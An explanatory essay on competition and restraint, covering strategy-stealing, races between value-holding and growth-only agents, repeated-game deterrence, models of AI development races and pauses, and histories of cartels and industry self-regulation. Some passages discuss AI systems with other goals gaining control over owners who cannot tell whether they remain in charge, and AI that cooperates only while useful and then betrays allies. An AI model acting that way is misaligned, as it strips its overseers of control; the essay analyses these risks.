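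In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applied the idea to competition between people and AI systems that do not share their goals. He assumed that whatever such an AI could do to gain flexible influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. Flexible influence consists of things like money, land and computing power, which help with almost any goal. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* describes the same idea in two phases, first gaining influence and later using it.

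Suppose three owners each start with $100 million and earn 5 percent a year. The first cares only about growth. The second wants to pay for clinics but reinvests everything for the first fifty years. The third also wants to pay for clinics, and spends 2 percent of her wealth on them at the end of every year.

| Owner | Wealth after 50 years | Spent on clinics so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only growth | $1,147 million | – |
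| Wants clinics, waits | $1,147 million | – |
| Wants clinics, spends 2% a year | $418 million | $230 million |

After fifty years, the owner who spends as she goes has about 36 percent of what each of the others has. The growth rate doesn't affect this figure, because she keeps 98 percent of her wealth each year, and 0.98 to the fiftieth power is about 0.36. After a century she would have 13 percent. The patient owner has exactly as much as the growth-seeker and can now pay for far more clinics than the spender has built, though she gave no help to anyone who fell ill in the meantime.

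In the comments on his post, Christiano said he meant strategy-stealing as a premise for other arguments. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested treating it as something to work toward, since people may have to do a lot to make it true.

### When the spending can start

In year 50, the patient owner can buy 5 percent more clinics if she waits another year, and the same will be true the year after. An owner who always waits for this reason never builds any, and nobody could tell her apart from the growth-seeker. But if the patient owner starts spending 2 percent a year while her rivals keep reinvesting, she will fall behind as fast as the owner who never waited, so she can keep what she has gained only if the competition ends.

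Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, described a race that ends, in which two civilizations begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build copies of themselves at each star. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast as the Locusts and start creating happy lives once there are no stars left to settle.

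The Eudaimonian probes must carry instructions for what to do later. Shulman guessed that these might add one part in a billion to the probes' data, and that the extra weight might slow them by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, less than the difference a few meteorite impacts could make. In an endless universe even that delay would eventually matter, but cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years.

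One commenter replied that the plan would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person that patient.

Competition on Earth has no clear end point, and whether an owner can stop competing depends on what she wants. Someone who wants to endow one clinic needs a fixed sum and can stop when she has it. A state that wants to be safe from its neighbors has to keep up with them for as long as they keep growing.

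### Goals that cannot wait

Some goals have a deadline. A shopkeeper who wants to spend evenings with her children can't work until nine for fifteen years and then take the evenings off, because the children will have grown up. An employer who wants to treat her staff well can't underpay them for fifty years and make it up to them when most have retired or died.

Other goals concern how an owner behaves. If she thinks it wrong to cheat customers, she can't meet that goal by cheating them now and using the proceeds to be honest later. Strategy-stealing suits owners who care only about results in the distant future. Even they may find that the fastest way to grow causes harm that they mind and their rivals don't. An owner who has to keep people fed and healthy must also spend resources on them that a rival without dependents does not.

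Christiano suggested setting aside the part of people's goals that concerns the near future. He argued that people who care less about the distant future than their rivals would lose some influence over it, but only once, and that the competition would then go on as before. Wei Dai objected that a single loss could still forfeit much of the future's potential value, especially if people would later wish they had cared more. Christiano said he worried about this too, particularly that people might hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

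Dai also argued that a faithful AI, which defers to its owner even when she is wrong, will do worse than a rival AI with no owner. Christiano answered that the owner would give a broad instruction, such as to gain resources and make sure she stays in control of them, rather than a specific one, such as to start a car company. This could work if the owner can tell whether she is still in control, which is hard when the AI understands the business much better than she does.

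### Owners who change and successors who differ

The patient owner may die before the race ends, or she may lose interest in clinics. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that control of her fortune passes permanently to someone who doesn't care about them. After fifty years, there is a 36 percent chance that the fortune will still go to clinics. Because the fortune grows by 5 percent a year, the expected amount that reaches the clinics still grows by 2.9 percent a year, so waiting is worthwhile on average. If the yearly chance of losing control were above about 4.8 percent, she would do better to build the clinics now. Some people give to charity while they are young because they fear that they will later stop wanting to.

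Competition can itself change a company's goals. An owner who spends fifty years hiring and promoting whoever makes the company grow fastest may leave it in the hands of people who like growth. Charters can slow this down, but Carlsberg's foundation rewrote its charter when restraint became expensive.

Shulman expected machines to preserve their goals much better than living things preserve their genes, because a computer can compare several copies of a file and correct any errors. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom agreed that copying errors would be negligible. But he pointed out that new goals can also emerge when a mind learns, gains abilities or combines with other minds, which checking copies would not prevent. Preventing it might require a society to ban experiment and improvement altogether, and he thought such a ban undesirable in itself. He suggested that someone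 about to modify her own mind could first appoint a trusted overseer, perhaps a copy of herself, with the power to reverse the change.

Such precautions cost something. If one owner spends 1 percent of her wealth each year making sure that her successors share her goals, and an otherwise identical owner doesn't, the first will have only 37 percent as much as the second after a century. The second owner's successors will be richer, though they may want something she would have hated. Selection would then favor owners who don't care what their successors want. Britain lost control of its American colonies, but the English language and English law spread much farther than they would have if Britain had founded only colonies it was sure to keep.

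Carelessness is also risky, because a successor with other goals may rob or ruin the owner who appointed it. If a careless owner had more than a 1 percent chance each year of losing everything in this way, caution would do better on average.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge applied the same problem to distance in a keynote at a San Diego workshop in December 2025. An AI that sends a copy of itself to another star has to wait years for each reply, and the copy may change in the meantime. If it expects the copy to change too much, it has no reason to send one. So how far an owner can spread without losing its goals depends on how reliably it can pass them on.

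### Races that everyone would stop, and rivals who would not

Owners can lose what they value through competition in two ways that call for different remedies. In a *negative-sum* race, the competitors together end up with less than they could have had. Suppose two civilizations each burn half of every galaxy they reach in order to get to the next one sooner. Neither gains on the other, and each ends up with half of what it could have had. The remedy is an agreement to end the race that each side can trust. Both would want such an agreement, even if one wants happy people and the other wants paper clips, because both have a use for the galaxies.

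Locusts have no use for a galaxy except as fuel, so they gain nothing from slowing the race and would refuse an agreement to do so. Similarly, a baker who hates working on Sundays might agree to close that day with a rival who hates it too, but not with one who enjoys it. The Eudaimonians are at a disadvantage because they want resources left over. They can copy the Locusts and burn just as much, but then they can't use those resources for what they value.

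Shulman thought this disadvantage would be small in space, because burning resources for speed makes sense mainly at the beginning. As the universe fills up, there are fewer places left to reach, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last ones they settled. If he was wrong, the Eudaimonians would have to stop Locusts from arising or keep them small. Somebody would then need the power to decide which goals to forbid, and that power could do as much harm as the Locusts.

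Settlers may also be able to protect what they hold if defense is easier than attack. Suppose the Eudaimonians and the Locusts each hold 100 units of resources, and the Locusts commit everything to an attack. If a defender needs one unit for every ten the attacker sends, the Eudaimonians can use 10 for defense and keep 90 for happy lives. If they have to match the attack unit for unit, they will have nothing left. Distances between stars favor the defender, because an attacker has to carry everything with it. But the most productive structures in space may be very large and unable to dodge, which would make them easy to hit. On Earth the distances are short, and many nineteenth-century states could not defend themselves with the resources they had.

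Locusts want growth for its own sake, so they would never be tempted to spend on anything else. Few people have this goal, but competition favors those who do wherever they appear, even if nobody sets out to create them.

### What competition might remove

The philosopher Bostrom wrote his paper to challenge the belief that evolution tends toward better things. He imagined a time when people can scan their brains and run them as computer programs, called uploads. Uploads that buy arithmetic, language and eventually decision-making from specialist programs are more efficient than uploads that do everything themselves. Those that keep their full minds are like people who grow their own vegetables for pleasure, and they are gradually outcompeted. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

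In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except work. Humor, love, art and sport helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not give a competitive advantage in the future. He did not claim that either outcome was likely, only that nobody had good grounds for ruling it out.

He distinguished two senses in which conscious, playful beings could be outcompeted. They might run out of resources and die, or they might survive in the same numbers while their share of everything shrank. He considered the second a disaster too, because the growth-seekers would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

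Bostrom doubted that a free market would let people invest now and enjoy the returns later. Powerful growth-seekers might rob patient investors, openly or by getting governments to pass laws in their favor. The investors' own goals might change, or their descendants might want other things. And if a million people want happy beings to exist in the far future, each may leave the others to pay for it, because her own contribution makes almost no difference.

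He also saw that foresight could make matters worse. Groups that expect to be outcompeted may cut back on what they value before any rival has overtaken them, so a change that would otherwise be slow could happen at once. Shulman's plan also begins with cutting back early, so an outside observer cannot tell whether an owner has postponed her goals or given up on them.

Bostrom concluded that only a single authority with no outside competitors could control this kind of evolution, because any smaller group that held back would lose ground to the rest. But he noted that a war over resources would probably not simply set growth-seekers against everyone else. If advanced beings could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some who valued things besides growth might join the winning side on favorable terms and remain safe afterward.

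### What competition might leave standing

Millidge's keynote was mainly about whether competition among huge numbers of AI systems would destroy everything people value, and he doubted that it had to. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. One reason is that an organism has limited energy and can't be good at everything. Another is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a strategy does worse as it becomes more common, for instance because rivals specialize in beating it.

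Suppose ten shops share a street where evening customers spend $6,000 a day in total and early-morning customers spend $4,000, and each shop can serve only one group. With six evening shops and four morning shops, each takes in $1,000 a day. A morning shop that switched to evenings would take in only $857, so both kinds survive however hard the owners compete. But all ten owners might want only profit, so competition can preserve different strategies without preserving different goals.

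Millidge argues that human goals came out of competition. A group that cooperates usually beats individuals who don't, so evolution favored affection and friendship. Anger at cheats helped keep cooperation going. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas such as justice and duty, and taught them to each generation. He proposes conditions under which competition produces values like these.

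| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | No one can ignore everyone else | Some systems may become far more capable than others |
| Gains from trade | Cooperation pays | Systems with a single goal may have little to trade |
| A need to guard against cheating | Many values exist to prevent it | Systems that can read one another's minds may make cheating impossible |
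| Memory and reputation | Cheats suffer later | AI may do better than people here |
| Good communication | Large groups can cooperate | AI may do better than people here |
| Limited calculation | Rules such as "don't steal" save effort | Systems may work out afresh each time whether cheating pays |

Some of these differences would make AI systems more cooperative than people. They might never forget a betrayal and might merge instead of trading. Millidge also expected systems with decent goals to band together against one whose only goal was to make paper clips. Such an alliance would also help against Locusts, as long as no single system was stronger than all the rest combined.

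His evidence is weaker than it appears. Humans evolved through competition and have values they approve of, but any creature able to judge its values would probably approve of the ones its history had given it. Bostrom made a similar point about progress in general. Even if life usually went badly, the only creatures able to look back would be those whose history had gone well enough to produce them.

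People who commented on the published transcript raised a different objection: the cooperation that competition rewards may not include humans, and humans have not treated other species kindly. One commenter distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating because it is currently useful, since an AI that does only the latter will betray its allies once cooperation stops benefiting it. Another observed that companies keep agreements and protect their reputations, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Millidge appears to have replied that competition can produce goodness, and has done so in human evolution, while granting that cooperation among AI systems need not involve humans or resemble what people call good.

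## When is holding back in each rival's own interest?

Self-interest may be enough to keep rival owners cooperating as long as cooperation keeps benefiting each of them, though a commenter on Millidge's keynote worried about allies who cooperate only on those terms. The two bakers who both opened on Sundays chose only once, so neither lost anything later by opening. If they choose again every week, each can respond to the other's last choice, and a baker who foresees that response may close out of self-interest alone.

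### The threat of opening forever

Suppose each baker gets 3 in a week when both close on Sunday and 1 when both open. If only one opens, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each baker plans to close as long as the other does, but to open every Sunday from then on if the other opens even once. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. Game Theory 101's *Grim Trigger in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the name comes from the strategy's lack of forgiveness.

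The threat works only on a baker who cares enough about the future. Let the *discount factor*, *δ*, be what a payoff of 1 next week is worth to her today. If she always closes, she gets 3 every week, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. If she opens this Sunday, she gets 5 now and 1 every week afterward, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that closing is at least as good when

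3 ≥ 5(1 − *δ*) + *δ*

so *δ* must be at least 0.5. In general, let *T* be the payoff from cheating a rival who holds back, *R* the payoff when both hold back and *P* the payoff when neither does. Restraint can last if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The numerator is the gain from one week of cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss from each later week of retaliation. *16.6 Supergames*, a textbook chapter that derives the same result for two firms setting prices, also shows that a firm gains nothing by planning to cheat later, because cheating, if profitable at all, is most profitable right away.

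When rivals compete repeatedly, foresight can give them a reason to hold back, which it couldn't in the one-period model of AI layoffs. But repetition doesn't guarantee restraint. If each baker expects the other to open every Sunday whatever happens, both will open.

The more patient a baker is, the less she needs to trust her rival before closing. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) studies players who don't know how patient their rivals are. Suppose the other baker either follows grim trigger or is too impatient to close at all. With a discount factor of 0.6, she should close on the first Sunday only if she thinks he is at least 50 percent likely to be patient. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 6 percent chance is enough, because she risks one bad week for a chance at a long run of good ones.

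### When cheating takes time to notice

If a baker can open secretly for four weeks before her rival finds out, she collects 5 in each of those weeks before retaliation begins. The condition becomes *δ*⁴ ≥ 0.5, which raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.84. If cheating stays hidden for twelve weeks, the required discount factor is about 0.94.

With these payoffs, restraint can last if money at the end of the hidden period is worth at least half as much as money now. An owner who values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's could be deterred even if her cheating stayed hidden for six and a half years. But the discount factor also has to account for the chance that the contest ends. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that one of the rivals fails or wins outright, her yearly discount factor falls to 0.63, and she can be deterred only if her cheating would be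 discovered within a year and a half.

### More rivals and a last round

Additional rivals usually make cheating more tempting. Suppose several bakers sell identical bread and agree to keep the price high, sharing a weekly profit of 12. A baker who slightly undercuts the rest takes all 12 for a week, after which a price war leaves everyone with no profit. Keeping the agreement is in each baker's interest only if the discount factor is at least 0.5 with two bakers, 0.75 with four, and 0.9 with ten, because each has a smaller share to lose. Trust also becomes harder. If each rival is independently 95 percent likely to keep the agreement, a baker can reasonably trust one rival, but the chance that nine all keep it is only 63 percent.

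In theory, holding back is harder to sustain when both rivals know which week is the last. On the last Sunday nobody can retaliate, so both bakers open. They then have nothing to lose by opening the Sunday before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, another textbook chapter, explains that theorists work backward because even a five-round prisoner's dilemma gives each player more than two billion possible strategies.

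People don't reason back that far. The students in Friedman and colleagues' market game stopped colluding only in the last few periods before they changed partners. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots they knew would follow grim trigger, and varied the probability of another round. First-round cooperation was higher than theory predicted and rose with that probability. Some players cooperated at first and then defected, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon.

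Even if rivals don't know when their competition will end, an agreement to hold back can fail if the end is likely to come soon. If there is a 60 percent chance that this week is the last, the discount factor can't exceed 0.4, and the bakers' agreement fails. Companies that expect one of them to gain an unbeatable lead soon are in a similar position, because the winner won't need to fear what the losers do next.

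### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop their technology at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or institutional readiness, rises at a constant speed slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

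Each firm's profit before a disaster is e^(*αA* − *βB*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both profits grow if the firms advance together. *Racing* means developing at full speed, and *pacing* means keeping to the speed of the threshold.

Suppose full speed adds one unit of capability a year and the threshold rises by half a unit a year. Let *α* be 0.4 and *β* be 0.2, so that profits grow by 20 percent a year when both firms race and 10 percent when both pace. Suppose also that the firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year, and that the rate of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. The table applies the formulas to two firms that both start at the threshold, and gives the value of each course in years of current profit.

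| Rate of disaster above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 10.0 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 15% a year | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% a year | 3.3 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

The answer changes at disaster rates of 10 and 20 percent. Racing together adds 10 points a year to profit growth, so below 10 percent the firms are better off racing, and no threat can make them hold back permanently.

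When the danger of a race is between 10 and 20 percent, both firms would rather pace, and they can. If one speeds up, the other follows at once, so the first gains almost no lead and faces the danger of a race. But racing can also last. If one firm is slightly ahead and its rival races whatever happens, the leader could avoid a 15 percent danger by slowing to the threshold speed, but it would give up 20 points of growth, half of its *α*, so it keeps racing. Above 20 percent, it would slow down even if its rival kept racing.

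Fudenberg and Koh show that when the danger stays below the upper line, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. The bakers' condition also included *T*, the payoff from cheating. *T* drops out here because each firm sees the other's speed immediately, so a firm that cheats has no time to profit before its rival can respond.

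Restraint that benefits both firms is not always the safest kind. For some values of profit growth, discounting and risk, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

### Patience, faster safety work and a late start

Progress in safety can make pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rose by three quarters of a unit a year, racing would add only 5 points to profit growth, and the dividing lines would fall to 5 and 10 percent. A 15 percent rate of disaster would then rule out permanent racing. But if danger increases in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can, because they pull away from the threshold so slowly that the danger stays small for a long time.

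Patience matters less than it did for the bakers. When the rate of disaster is constant above the threshold, the dividing lines don't depend on how much the firms discount the future. When the rate rises with distance, more patient firms are more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

The model also implies that firms can wait too long for a pause to be in their interest, because capability already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause while profits stop growing. With a 15 percent rate of disaster, two equally capable firms would pause together only if the threshold could rise to their level within about 1.3 years. At 25 percent, they would wait up to 2.5 years.

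### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A new model affects profits and danger, and becomes visible to the rival, only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly races for a year while its rival paces gains half a unit of capability. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap. The first firm's profits stay about a tenth higher than in an even race until a disaster ends them.

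In the numerical example, when the rate of disaster is 15 percent, pacing survives lags of up to about four years, so an ordinary delay before release would not undermine it. Closer to the dividing line, pacing survives only shorter lags, about 17 months at 12 percent and about 8 months at 11 percent. Above 20 percent, pacing can last with any lag, because each firm would pace even if the other didn't retaliate.

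Racing can also last with any lag, however great the danger. If two firms are level and one races whatever the other does, that firm alone determines how far the frontier is above the threshold, so the other loses profit by slowing down without making anyone safer.

Both firms might therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator, such as the AI testing organization METR, work inside each firm. Revealing progress helps only if both firms already prefer pacing together to racing together.

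### When knowing more makes the race worse

An earlier model gives a reason to be wary of such openness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

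A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table gives the probability of disaster for two such teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
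| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When every capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. With an enmity of 1, that is worth trying whenever the leader's safety is above 0.3, so the leader must cut its safety to 0.3 and accept a 70 percent chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has no reason to think it is in a close race.

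Less hostile teams take fewer risks, and information affects them differently. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the probability of disaster falls from 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 percent when everything is public. Adding teams usually raises the probability of disaster. With five hostile teams and a maximum capability of 2, the probabilities in the second row of the table rise to 60, 67 and 67 percent.

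These results also depend on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead lets a state's chance of winning rise with its lead. Public information is then more dangerous than private information only when small leads are likely to decide the race. In one example, the change comes when a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. When luck matters more, states that learn they are close have less to gain by cutting safety.

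In their historical cases, the United States hurried when it overestimated Soviet progress and also when it learned of real progress. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and America rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 also made the United States hurry, because it showed how far the Soviets had come. The cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since both come from the same rivalry and had other causes.

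### Knowledge of strength and knowledge of conduct

In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge hurts partly because the teams choose their safety levels only once. A team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its own safety in advance. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, and the prospect of this response keeps both slow.

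The models also differ in what competitors learn and how much a lead is worth. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, which nobody can change, and a slightly stronger team wins everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms start level, so each can tell from a rival's capability whether that rival has kept to the agreed speed, and a small lead brings only a little extra profit.

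If this is right, an evaluator would provide most of the benefit by reporting only whether each company had kept to a limit. Publishing exactly how close the companies were to one another could be harmful if they expected a single winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that uncertainty about relative capability makes a moratorium stable in more cases. It models two states deciding once whether to accept a moratorium on AI far more capable than people.

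Learning about a rival's conduct can also hurt if trust is low. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, that only continued development is dangerous, and that a rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the delay is usually very long, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because the first to stop would make no more progress while its rival kept advancing.

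They then suppose that each firm fears its rival may never be willing to stop. In one of their examples, each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, and racing brings disaster after a year on average. If a firm takes more than about 28 months on average to notice what its rival has done, the two can still stop simultaneously. If the delay is between 7 and 28 months, neither stops, because each would rather keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. Below 7 months, a firm does better to stop first, since a willing rival will soon notice and follow. Improving monitoring can therefore destroy an agreement to stop, unless it shortens the delay to less than 7 months.

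### Third firms, newcomers and disagreement

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their limit on how far firms will go extends to any number of firms, not just two, if all see each other's decisions immediately. The pacing model has no such extension. Its danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so one company that prefers racing is enough to endanger the rest.

Pacing also gives newcomers time to catch up, because a firm that is behind can race without danger until it reaches the threshold. In the numerical example, an entrant two units behind would draw level with the leaders in four years. The leaders would then have lost their lead and some of their profits, and the entrant would need its own reason to pace.

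In the model, both firms also know the rate of disaster. If one put it at 15 percent and the other at 5, the second would expect 10 years of profit from racing and 6.7 from pacing, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it. The threshold in the model rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, but in practice a company might speed it up by moving staff from development to safety research.

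The disaster also has to threaten everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental race between two or more companies in which unsafe development always pays more in the current round, but only the company that took the risk may later lose everything it has earned. Each company has reason to be careful itself, but a rival's recklessness harms it only by lowering its chance of winning. It may even gain if the rival fails, so it has much less reason to offer a mutual slowdown.

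## How long have agreements to hold back lasted?

Patient, well-informed rivals can find it worthwhile to hold back, but we need historical records to learn how often they have done so and for how long. The best records are of *cartels*, groups of firms that agree to charge more or produce less than they would if they competed. Cartels usually hurt customers, and most rich countries now ban them, but their members face the same temptation to cheat as any other rivals who agree to hold back.

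### What ends cartels

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels going back to the nineteenth century. The average lifetime ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across samples, and the median was about five or six. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while between 12 and 37 percent lasted ten years or more. Makers of aluminum phosphide, a pesticide, agreed to raise prices in January 1990 and had given up by November because one large producer refused to cooperate. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a hundred years before its first breakdown. Ordinary businesses aren't much more durable. More than 60 percent of firms that entered American industries between 1963 and 1982 left within five years.

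Many economists have expected secret cheating to destroy cartels. In four samples of international cartels, cheating and disagreement together ended between 24 and 59 percent of the cartels, depending on the sample. Detailed histories of single industries, which make it possible to separate the two causes, show that cheating ended only three of 50 cartels in 19 industries. New competitors ended just over a third, failure to agree on terms about a quarter, and wars and legal action another quarter.

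A cartel's success helps cause its two most common problems. High prices attract newcomers, and the longer a cartel lasts, the more likely it is that circumstances have changed since its members made their agreement. Suppose four bakers agree that each will sell a quarter of the town's bread. Five years later, one has a better oven and wants 40 percent. The other three would each have to give up a fifth of their sales, even though nobody has cheated.

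Successful cartels work hard to monitor their members. European makers of cartonboard reported their orders, production and sales to a Swiss company, Fides, which returned only the combined totals. A firm could use these to work out whether its own share was slipping. In the citric acid cartel of 1991–95, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less than its quota.

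Compensation plans seem to work better than retaliation. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that international cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were much less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may be a symptom of a failing cartel rather than the cause, since in theory a threat like grim trigger is never carried out when it works.

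Large cartels lasted longer than theory predicts. In one study of American cartels that the government prosecuted, 64 percent of those with more than ten members lasted six years or more, compared with 52 percent of the smaller ones. Large cartels usually relied on a trade association to organize them, which may also have made them easier for prosecutors to find. In the international cartels of the 1990s, every group of more than about half a dozen firms had help from an industry association or a government.

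### Sugar refiners who met every week

Fourteen firms that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States formed the Sugar Institute in December 1927. They agreed to announce their prices openly and give nobody a secret discount, but they did not fix a price or divide up the market. One refiner's sugar is much like another's, so a small hidden discount could win many customers. The agreement made such discounts easier to spot.

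The economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes from the members' weekly meetings, and Levenstein and Suslow summarize their findings. Members used the meetings to interpret their rules and to adjust them when demand changed. Firms kept finding indirect ways to cut prices, such as paying for a customer's storage, and the members wrote new rules to stop them. A firm accused of cheating could defend itself by giving evidence or by arguing that the accusation made no sense.

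Some firms did cheat. Outside the South, the others either ignored it or matched the discount, and they did not start a price war. Such mild retaliation can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose one of the two bakers opens on a Sunday when she had promised to close, the other opens alone the next Sunday, and then both close again. The first baker gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. She gains nothing by cheating if a payoff next week is worth at least two thirds as much to her as one today. If the retaliation never ended, that threshold would be only slightly lower, at one half. Mild retaliation also does much less harm if the accusation turns out to be wrong.

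The government sued the Sugar Institute in 1931, and in 1936 the Supreme Court upheld most of a lower court's order against its practices. The agreement had lasted about eight years, and its members had not abandoned it.

### Liquor advertising and commercial breaks

American distillers kept their advertising off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no federal law required it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* reports that no documented history explains why they did so. Prohibition had ended only in 1933, so distillers had reason not to provoke Congress. Anyone with a television could see if a company broke the ban, but the distillers' trade association could do little to punish it.

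Beer and wine companies had made no such promise. By 1996 spirits sales had been falling for fifteen years, and Seagram, a large distiller, began to test the ban. In March it showed a spot for Crown Royal whiskey during a horse-riding event on cable television. According to the Los Angeles Times (1996), Seagram called this a sponsor's message because the code allowed sponsorship but not commercials. In June it ran the same spot on a local station in Corpus Christi, Texas, and complained that the ban penalized distillers while beer and wine faced no restrictions. Another company, Allied Domecq, had already been broadcasting brandy ads for five years.

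In November 1996, eight months after Seagram's first spot, the distillers' trade association dropped its ban on radio and television advertising. The other distillers had the same complaint as Seagram, so they had little reason to punish Seagram. The ban had lasted sixty years on radio and forty-eight on television.

National television networks kept refusing liquor commercials for longer. NBC agreed in December 2001 to air them for the British company Diageo but backed out the following March under pressure from Congress, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

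Many stations once agreed among themselves to keep liquor ads off the air. The National Association of Broadcasters adopted a television code in 1952, and stations that followed it could display a seal, which they could lose for breaking the rules. The code barred advertising for hard liquor and limited the time for commercials. By the 1970s, the limit for network stations in the evening was about nine and a half minutes an hour.

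The Justice Department sued the association in 1979, arguing that limiting the supply of advertising time made advertisers pay more for it. In March 1982 a federal judge ruled against one of its rules, a ban on advertising two or more products in a commercial shorter than a minute. The association suspended its advertising rules, agreed to a settlement later that year and then dropped the whole code. Antitrust law ended this agreement after thirty years, although most members were still keeping to it. AI companies now face an antitrust suit too.

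### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the American industry's trade association created a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

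Members accepted ten principles and more than a hundred management practices, such as continually reducing waste. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress in a report that its chief executive signed. The association could expel a company that kept ignoring the program, but it expelled none in the program's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies using toxic emissions records from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more for their size and industry were also more likely to be members.

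The evidence that members did worse is not firm. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. They were more confident that the program had not helped.

In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for the kinds of companies that join. They examined 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and again found that members had not cut pollution more than comparable non-members. In several estimates, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher. The average plant was cutting this figure by about 6 percent a year, so membership set a plant back by a year or more.

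Responsible Care has lasted more than 35 years, and its members now undergo outside audits. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut greenhouse gas emissions relative to output by 14 percent since 2017, but it doesn't compare members with other companies. For at least the first twelve years, there is little sign that the program made members do anything they would not have done anyway, which may be one reason so few left.

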